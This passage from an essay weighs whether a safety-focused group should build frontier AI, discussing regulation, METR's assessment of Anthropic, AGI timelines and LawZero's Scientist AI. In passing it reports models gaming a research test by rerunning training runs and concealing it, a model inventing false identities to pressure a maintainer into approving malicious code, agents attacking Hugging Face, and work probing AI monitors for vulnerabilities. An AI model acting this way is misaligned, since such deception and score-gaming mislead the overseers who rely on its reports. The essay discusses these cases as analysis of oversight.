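People who defend building sometimes argue that governments can't regulate frontier AI well without help from people who have trained it. In the formula, this belief affects p, the risk a lab removes by improving policy. If good rules depend on builders, it helps to have one who cares about safety, but p is smaller if officials can learn what they need in other ways.

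### What a regulator has to know

"Expertise" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a regulator can get most of them without training a frontier model.

| What the regulator needs to know | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Which tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Access to models |
| Where to set limits | How much risk is acceptable, and which test result counts as too much | Neither for the first part, access for the second |
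| How to check compliance | Whether a company's monitors catch an AI agent that breaks the rules | Access to the company's systems |
| What is happening inside now | How capable the unreleased models are | Access to records and staff |
| What is coming | When AI will do most AI research | Public data for a rough forecast, access for a better one |

Outsiders have done much of the work on what to measure, and Anthropic tracks its own progress with a version of Epoch AI's index. But as models improve, fewer tests are hard enough to measure them. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. For Mythos 5.1 that September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It had ten business days to run a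 few tests of its own. Evaluators who run short of hard tests depend more on the companies for information, but they don't need a frontier model of their own.

How much risk the public should accept is a political question, and people who train models have no special authority to answer it. Turning the answer into a rule is harder. California and New York apply their main AI safety laws to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses systemic risk. Officials can set such a threshold without inside knowledge, but it's crude, because a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one.

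A limit based on what a model can do would fit the danger better, but insiders also struggle to tell when a model has reached it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

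Checking compliance takes access and some skill at attacking systems, but a few outsiders can evidently find vulnerabilities that a company's own staff haven't fixed. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

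A developer knows what is happening inside its own company, but a regulator needs to know what is happening inside every company building frontier AI. Anthropic, for example, can't tell officials how capable Google's unreleased models are. A law requiring every developer to give officials access could provide that information.

Forecasts improve with access too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest steady progress with a single jump, but its unreleased models make that much harder to believe. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 percent in 2026. But even Anthropic's own staff did not agree on how much of their recent acceleration came from AI, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

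### Knowledge and the will to use it

A government can know what a good rule would be and still not adopt it. Karnofsky thinks governments lack political will more than expertise, which fits his view that officials are more willing to require what companies already do.

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that most policymakers in 2023 and 2024 saw little reason to do more than leave AI alone. He adds that nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have missed the real risks even if governments had wanted to act. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, which could supply evidence for stricter rules later. By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence was strong enough for binding regulation.

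Events seem to have done more than expert advice to make governments willing to act. Amodei's main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage AI could do to computer security. METR's president, Chris Painter, also submitted testimony to the US Senate about an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Both events involved frontier developers, but they don't show that governments need a safety-minded one. Another company's model with the same abilities as Mythos would probably have alarmed officials too, though perhaps only after criminals had used it.

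Political will and expertise each make the other more valuable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perfect rules would remove 4 points of risk, that the government has a 20 percent chance of acting, and that rules based on current knowledge would be half as effective as perfect ones. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.4 points. Doubling the chance of action adds 0.4 points, while making the rules three-quarters as effective as perfect ones adds only 0.2. If a disaster then raises the chance of action to 80 percent, the same improvement in the rules adds 0.8 points. Expertise is therefore most valuable right after a crisis, when officials have the least time to acquire it.

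If Karnofsky is right, an organization that stays out gives up less than the argument from expertise suggests. People can organize voters, brief legislators and draft bills without a frontier model. A builder can also increase political will, by showing that a rule is affordable or by paying for a campaign. Amodei says Anthropic will spend substantial money supporting its proposals on model testing and job losses. But that money comes from selling AI, and competitors can spend their own revenue opposing the same rules.

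The expertise needed also depends on the rule. If a government wants to stop all training above a certain size, it mainly has to find the large data centers and see what they are doing. If it wants to allow any model that a company can show to be safe, it has to judge the company's evidence. People who favor a halt therefore need less help from insiders than people who favor careful development.

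### Who supplied the knowledge behind three sets of rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their obligations under the AI Act. All three build on frameworks that companies had adopted voluntarily, so insiders supplied much of the starting material.

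People outside the frontier developers did most of the work of turning it into rules. SB 53 drew on a 2025 report by a group that California's governor had convened. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the head of the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organization. The group used history and law to draw lessons from other industries, including tobacco, where companies had hidden what they knew about their products' harms.

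Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and used to work for the data company Palantir. The act's final version closely follows California's law. In Europe, independent experts led the drafting of the code, and about a thousand participants, including AI companies, commented on it. Bengio, who now urges people to leave those companies, chaired the working group on technical safeguards. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models.

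Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. This is evidence of political support, but it doesn't show that the company gave the drafters knowledge they lacked. Its support may still have mattered, because opponents find it harder to call a rule unworkable when a leading developer says it can comply.

But these rules are an easy test of outsiders' expertise. They mostly require companies to explain what they do, so the drafters didn't have to know which safeguards work. Even the EU's code, the most demanding of the three, lets developers define the levels of risk they will accept. Writing a law that set how secure a model must be, or when a company must stop training, would require much more technical knowledge.

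### METR inside Anthropic

METR's study at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn when they have access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mainly to analyze data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

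METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised METR. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9.

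When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with much less confidence, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup.

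Access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but said it was less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was just about true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

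METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions and for counting a missing answer as a "no." METR found that the report's evidence did not justify its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although it agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence. Anthropic had the expertise to do better but lacked someone with a reason to challenge its argument before publication.

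In the November assessment, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to redact most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe where they mattered. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the RSP, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the central question, even though METR wrote that much of what Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

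The redactions kept information from the public but not from METR. A regulator bound by confidentiality could likewise read the full version without passing it to Anthropic's competitors. That would largely solve the regulator's problem, though voters and independent researchers would still have to trust the regulator's account.

METR's dependence on Anthropic's permission is harder to fix. Midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision. The check would have provided useful evidence about k, the chance that a lab keeps its commitments. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It acknowledged that criticizing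 the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

So METR had enough expertise to correct Anthropic's public account, but no power to make the company answer.

### Power with little expertise

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. A June executive order had called for companies to give the government early access to top models voluntarily, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this arrangement works like a licensing system anyway.

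Officials took two leading models off the market for 19 days without needing a new AI law or a frontier lab. It's much less clear whether they had good reasons, because outsiders can't tell what standard they applied or whether it was the same for every company. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

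A quick test might have told officials little, as METR's evaluation of Mythos 5 shows. In that evaluation, published three days before the withdrawal, METR judged that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But its tests could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities. An official with similar evidence could reasonably worry about a model without being able to say how dangerous it was or what would make it safe.

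The withdrawal shows that officials can stop a product without publicly explaining how they judged it, which leaves developers guessing what they have to fix. It is not evidence of what officials with no expertise would do, because the government had some. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has staff who test AI models, and METR belongs to its AI safety consortium.

Leading developers pledged in September's White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters reports that the six companies that agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors have until December 31 to do so. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

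The companies will therefore have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor can use that month to learn how a company works, but can't yet judge whether it meets the standards. Writing the standards will take more expertise than withdrawing a model did, because someone has to decide, for example, how quickly a company must detect an agent that has escaped its test environment and which employees can overrule a safety team.

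### What Amodei offers lawmakers

In his second essay on pacing, Amodei proposes principles for federal law. As Mowshowitz lists them, they cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants these to be minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new law.

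The proposals build on those Amodei made in June, which would require third parties to test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration oversees aircraft.

Most of these ideas come from older industries, and an outsider could have proposed them. The speed limit depends most on inside knowledge, because designing it requires knowing when a new model starts helping to train the next one and how long safety staff need to examine it first. Anthropic can test its own two-week waiting period and tell lawmakers about the drawbacks of the delay.

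In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's September proposals would all benefit Anthropic. If a law requires practices that Anthropic already follows, only its rivals have to change. Karpf also cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to lead, could do much more to enforce existing law and hold AI companies liable for harm. Writing new rules with the industry's help can draw attention away from these powers.

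In his first essay on pacing, Amodei acknowledged that critics accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulators. The best reply is that parts of his plan would work against Anthropic's interests. A company trying to protect itself would want one weak federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. In his second essay, published after Karpf's criticism, Amodei opposes both provisions. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him on these two points. The plan's speed limit would also mainly restrict companies that advance the frontier, including Anthropic.

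This reply works for only some of the proposals. Amodei would make companies pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, which is easier on them than making them pay for any harm their models cause. The June plan would also let the government block models only for the four listed risks, so it couldn't block one for putting people out of work. Both choices are defensible, but they also protect companies like Anthropic.

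A company can have selfish reasons for proposing a good rule. Officials therefore need people who understand the technology and have no stake in the company to tell them which proposals are sound, especially when they also get help from insiders.

### Getting expertise without building

The easiest way for a government to learn what AI companies do is to require them to disclose it. The California and New York laws already require disclosure, and California also protects employees who report serious dangers. But companies write the disclosures themselves, and METR's reviews show how much a risk report can leave out. Legislators can also demand documents. Mowshowitz relays a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the evidence that readers of METR's assessment couldn't see.

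Embedded evaluators can check what disclosures leave out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported in October that the six had desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

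Karpf doubts that this arrangement can work without legal force. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit them because governments insist. He thinks evaluators with desks at Anthropic will be closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He argues that if they earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

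METR's experience supports part of this criticism. It could not require the check that Anthropic dropped, and a member of its team received a job offer. But that person turned it down, and METR publicly criticized its host. METR has also secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it can hire more staff without taking the companies' money. Six people are still very few for a company with more than 5,000 employees. A law could address both problems by giving evaluators a right to information and funding enough of them.

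Governments and nonprofits can also hire the companies' former employees. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recruited Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead its research. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the institute's tests, Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of harm outside the test. A government can evidently find alarming behavior in a frontier model without training one.

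Former employees' knowledge goes out of date, especially if companies are now improving their models twice as fast as before. Those who become regulators may also own shares in their old employer. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, and the same rule would make sense for regulators. Existing labs produce plenty of former employees, so regulators can hire them without anyone having to start another company.

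Builders can still give evaluators internal access before a law requires it, which outsiders can't do. Anthropic gave METR what METR called "unprecedented access to internal data," and lawmakers can now see that the arrangement is workable. OpenAI has let evaluators test its monitoring, and Sam Altman supports giving them employee-like access, so some of this might have happened without Anthropic, though probably later and in less depth.

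In the invented example, building and abstaining came out equal when rivals would have made 80 percent of the lab's progress anyway. In that calculation, the lab removed 0.6 points of risk through better policy (p = 0.6). If outsiders, former employees and other labs would have achieved half of that without the lab, p falls to 0.3, the left side of the formula falls from 1.2 to 1.05, and abstaining is better by 0.15 points.

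## How the time remaining changes the answer

The time left before AI becomes dangerous affects almost every term in the formula. Outsiders can learn what a regulator needs to know and help turn that knowledge into law, but this usually takes years. A company that already has a frontier model can try a new safety method on it the same week.

Researchers call their estimates of the time remaining "timelines." Each strategy has a deadline, after which its results can no longer change what happens. For example, a safety method has to exist before developers train the model that needs it, and a law has to take effect before companies do what it forbids.

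### Different events with similar names

People who say that AGI is two years away can mean different things by "AGI". *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an article in The Decoder, describes the scale Legg uses. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including rare achievements such as a new scientific theory, and superintelligence comes after that.

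Automating AI research is a separate event from building an AI that matches most people at most tasks. A system could run machine-learning experiments better than any person and still be bad at managing a hotel. An AI that matched most people at most tasks might not match the best researchers at Anthropic. The pace of AI progress could also double while people still direct all the research.

For someone choosing between building and abstaining, the automation of AI research is usually the most important of these events. Once AI systems can improve their successors without human help, the others could follow quickly. But some dangers could come earlier, since a criminal doesn't need AGI to misuse a model that is good at cyberattacks.

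### Where the estimates stand

On November 25, 2026, Legg provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In the earlier interview that The Decoder covered, he had put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent and said full AGI would follow three to six years later.

Demis Hassabis, another of the lab's founders, expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity.

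Hassabis probably expects faster progress than Legg, even though his headline date is later. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something similar to full AGI by late 2029. Legg may have shortened his estimate since then, but comparing the headline dates alone would still be misleading.

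Anthropic's November statement that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress is also a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives two ways a company can reach the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not seem close to doing. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

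In the filing, Anthropic relied on its expectations about future models. A day earlier, it had said that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Counting expectations is reasonable because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is finished, and Anthropic has admitted that it recognized one acceleration only afterward. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much faster they would make progress, and it had METR leave such forecasts out of its public assessment.

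That assessment, which estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He lists ways this could be wrong, such as a bottleneck nobody has hit yet or a decision by the labs to stop.

Other evidence points to more time. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment.

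At most seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Such help could be large and still leave the overall pace of progress unchanged if each new advance is harder to find. But the situation inside Google may also have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting a product.

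Epoch AI tested directly whether models can do research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a training method. The goal was to match the improvement from a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of that improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowered the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method still didn't fully match it, so models had trouble both finding an idea and carrying it out.

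This was one task, and the labs have stronger models that Epoch AI can't test. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also call progress exceptionally fast. Their result is compatible with METR's because AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to run a project alone.

Past forecasts give some reason to take the short estimates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. With the same proportional delay, Hassabis's forecast would put AGI two to nine years away, but Todd's comparison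 covers too short a period to show that the same delay applies to his forecast.

### How long each strategy takes

| What had to happen | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new lab trains a strong model | Anthropic's founding, 2021 | First Claude, spring 2022 | About 1 year |
| The lab leads its rivals in a major product | Anthropic's founding, 2021 | General release of Claude Code, May 2025 | About 4 years |
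| A voluntary practice becomes state law | Anthropic's RSP, September 2023 | California's governor signs SB 53, September 2025 | 2 years |
| Leading companies hire outside auditors after a scare | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Deadline of December 31, 2026 | Under 6 months |
| A nonprofit produces a different kind of AI | LawZero's founding, June 2025 | First working products, planned for 2027 | 1.5 to 2.5 years |

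A lab founded today would need much more time than Anthropic did to reach the frontier, or far more money. Anthropic launched with $124 million. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz. A new lab would also have to catch up while the leading models keep improving.

A law that limits how fast companies may train new models would probably take longer to pass than California's disclosure law, unless there were a crisis. Even Bengio, who has pressed for regulation, doubts that enough of it will come in time. But governments can act fast with powers they already have, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Outsiders can draft rules in advance for officials to use in a crisis, so their work has some value even if AGI is only two years away.

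### Short timelines help existing labs but make speed costlier

If dangerous AI is two years away, it will probably come from companies that are already at the frontier, using methods they are already developing. Their staff can apply safety research directly to the models most likely to be dangerous, while outside researchers first have to persuade one of those companies to use their work. But a new lab that needed 18 months to catch up would have only six months left in which to do any good.

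But a short timeline also makes each month of added speed more harmful. Suppose a lab's work brings dangerous AI forward by three months. Everyone else would lose an eighth of their time to prepare if two years were left, but only a fortieth if ten years were left. The lost months may also be the most useful ones, because researchers would have spent them studying models that were nearly dangerous.

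A lab that expects powerful AI soon may also be helping to bring it about sooner. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On that reading, Anthropic can't justify its strategy by treating the arrival date as entirely outside its influence, because its own plan helps determine that date.

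With so little time, builders would also have to rely on AI for much of the safety research, one of the valuable things Carlsmith hopes Anthropic will do. The Epoch AI test is a bad sign for this plan. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't mention them.

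Human researchers caught the trick because they could measure the training method's performance. It's harder to measure whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. Misleading results could therefore do more damage in safety research than in capability research, and AI may speed up capability research well before anyone can trust it with safety research. Bengio makes a related argument when he asks companies not to let untrusted AI design its successors. Models often recognize tests, so a model that seems honest during a test may not be honest otherwise.

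### Long timelines help outsiders and strain a lab's culture

Ten years would be enough to pass several laws, fix their flaws and train a generation of researchers who have never worked at a frontier developer. Outsiders could also abandon an approach that failed and start another, which few of them would have time to do with two years left.

A long timeline is worse for a lab that depends on its founders' values. Anthropic grew from seven founders to more than 5,000 employees in about five years, and it dropped its promise to pause 29 months after making it. Neither fact proves that its culture is decaying, and the company later voluntarily delayed a training run. But over ten years, founders retire, quarrel or change their minds. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would take over from them, and Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

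### LawZero as a test case

In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that wants to build AI that is safe by design. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. LawZero is working on Scientist AI, the system without goals that Bengio had proposed that spring. It has to develop a new kind of AI and then get companies or governments to use it, which are two of the slower activities open to an outsider.

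Bengio thinks companies train their models in ways that create hidden goals. Models first learn to imitate people, including their wish to survive, and then learn to produce answers that people reward. In 80,000 Hours' *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he describes instead training a model to judge what is true. LawZero would use mostly the same text as other developers, but it would label a few statements, such as mathematical proofs and scientific measurements, as facts and the rest only as things that somebody said.

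The model then has to explain why people said what they did. If many people write that the Earth is flat, for example, the best explanation is that they hold a false belief. A user could ask the finished model whether a claim is true and get a probability, along with the model's confidence in that answer.

Such a model could serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio compares the agent to a prisoner and the guardrail to a guard, who must be honest even if the prisoner lies. Many existing monitors are too weak to keep up with very capable agents, and a monitor built from one of those agents might lie too. Predicting harm doesn't require goals, so Bengio thinks a guardrail can be both capable and honest.

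Bengio would turn the predictor into an agent by having it estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve a user's goal safely, then choosing among the actions using those estimates. If this works, it would address the complaint that customers want AI that does things. *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (Digital Journal, 2026) covered LawZero's formal safety case in July, but that case was for the version without goals. The mathematical guarantees hold only if training meets certain conditions, and they don't stop people from using a safe system for harmful ends.

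Government money for LawZero took time to arrive. Hemmadi (2026) reported in February that Canada had signed a letter of intent to back LawZero, which hoped to grow to more than 200 staff. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). This is the "more than $200 million" in Bengio's October letter. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reported that the money would pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada.

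LawZero therefore has more money than Anthropic had at its launch, but Anthropic has since raised more than 600 times as much. A frontier-scale Scientist AI would cost billions, according to 80,000 Hours, and Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure the money. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero intends to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with a guardrail as the first use.

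Critics object that this will be too late. If Legg is right, minimal AGI will probably exist by the end of that year, and LawZero will have little more than a first product. A guardrail built on an open-weight model would also start months behind the agents it is meant to monitor.

Bengio replies that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable, so people should try any promising approach, with or without a guarantee that it will work in time. He also thinks it would be foolish to put all the money into patching current systems. These are good reasons to try several approaches, but they don't show that Scientist AI deserves the next $200 million more than treaty verification or better evaluators do, because high stakes are a reason to fund all of them.

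His better reply is that the design is close to existing practice. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of networks, much of the same data and many of the same techniques, with a different training objective. A frontier developer could therefore adopt it without starting over, and LawZero wouldn't need to reach the frontier itself. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to retrain open-weight models. Retraining loses the mathematical guarantees, but it could quickly show whether honesty improves without a large drop in ability.

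The weak point of the Scientist AI plan is persuading a developer to switch to it. Bengio says the leading companies are so focused on surviving the competition that they concentrate on small changes to what already works. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that a company falling behind might take the risk, but neither named a candidate. The forum commenter Michael Dickens thinks Scientist AI is more promising after a global ban on superintelligence, when developers could build it carefully. If there is no ban, he expects many users to ask the honest AI how to build a superintelligence without asking whether the plan is safe.

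LawZero is a good investment if there are five or ten years left, or if governments slow the AI race. With two years left, it would have to produce convincing small-scale results by about the end of 2027 and find a developer willing to act on them immediately.

### Which safety research needs a frontier model

Much of the safety research LawZero plans can begin without a frontier model. Its safety case is mathematical, and comparing two training objectives can be done with small models, as long as they are the same size and learn from the same data. Bengio also wants research into how rival countries could check that each is keeping to a treaty, which depends more on understanding chips and data centers than on owning a leading model.

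Open-weight models are good enough for many other experiments. Researchers can study their internal workings, retrain them and try to make them misbehave. Bengio said in 2025 that his group was using the leading ones. But open models trail the frontier by four to ten months, depending on the test, so researchers who rely on them have to start later. A ten-month delay takes up more than 40 percent of a two-year timeline but only 8 percent of a ten-year one.

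Some work, such as METR's attacks on Anthropic's monitoring, requires access to a frontier model but not ownership of one. If companies keep granting that access, this work is a weak reason to found a lab.

Safety research depends most on developers when it changes how a leading model learns. An outsider can show that a training method makes a small model more honest, but only a developer can test the method on the next frontier model and use it there. If ten years remain, the outsider has time to publish the result and wait for a developer to adopt it, but if only two remain, a researcher who already works at a developer has a large advantage.

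### The formula with two years and with ten

Believing that timelines are short rather than long changes most of the terms in the base example, but not all in the same direction. The values below are again invented and describe a lab already at the frontier.

The chance that the lab keeps its commitments, k, depends on how long its culture has to last. Suppose a sound lab has a 70 percent chance of keeping its commitments when it matters most, and that each year there is an 8 percent chance that its culture decays and it stops being reliable. Then k is about 0.6 after two years, 0.5 after four and 0.3 after ten. The base example sets k at 0.5, which corresponds to a timeline of four years.

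The harm from the lab's capability progress, a, depends on what share of the remaining time that progress removes. If the lab brings dangerous AI forward by the same number of months on any timeline, the harm doubles from 3 to 6 points when the time left falls from four years to two. If a shorter timeline gives the lab less time to speed things up, so that it removes the same percentage of the time left, the harm stays at 3. The table uses the midpoint, 4.5. For ten years, the same reasoning gives a range of 1.2 to 3, with a midpoint of 2.1.

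| Term | Four years (base) | Two years | Ten years | Why it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n, norm-setting | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Rivals need time to copy a practice |
| s, safety research | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | With more time, outsiders find more of the same methods |
| p, better policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Two years is barely enough for a law, while ten also lets others supply the expertise |
| k, kept commitments | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Culture has less or more time to decay |
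| a, harm from progress | 3 | 4.5 | 2.1 | Each lost month is a larger or smaller share of the time left |
| r, replaceability | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Rivals have longer to fill a gap, but the lab also has longer to find things they wouldn't |
| o, lost outside work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Laws, training and new designs are slow |
| **Left side** | **1.2** | **1.32** | **0.69** | |
| **Right side** | **1.5** | **1.65** | **1.63** | |

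With two years left, abstaining is better by 0.33 points, almost the same margin as in the base example. The gains from building rise and less outside work is lost, but the greater harm from speed outweighs both changes. If that harm had stayed at 3, building would be better by 0.12 points; the two options are equal when it is 3.4. Someone who says that short timelines favor an existing lab is therefore assuming that the lab won't bring dangerous AI forward by much, which is easier to believe of a lab that delays its training runs than of one that races to automate its research.

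With ten years left, abstaining is better by 0.94 points. It would still be better even if rivals would have made all of the lab's progress anyway, because the outside work alone is worth more than the lab's discounted gains. Most of the gap comes from the decay in the lab's culture. Without that decay, k would stay at 0.7 and the two options would score nearly the same, at 1.61 and 1.63. A lab that expects a long wait should therefore work hard on rules that will bind its later leaders.

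The result for a new lab with two years left is much clearer. Suppose it reaches the frontier so late that its norm-setting, safety research and policy work together remove only 0.4 points of risk. With k at 0.6, the left side is 0.24, less than the 0.3 points the founders could have removed by working outside. Founding the lab would be a mistake even if it added nothing to the race.

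## Who is believed when they warn

Supporters of building often argue that officials will listen to a company that has seen the most capable models. Critics reply that such a company profits from making its product sound powerful. Whom officials believe affects p in the formula, because a lab can't do much to improve policy if officials don't trust it. It also affects o, because people outside the labs have to persuade the same officials.

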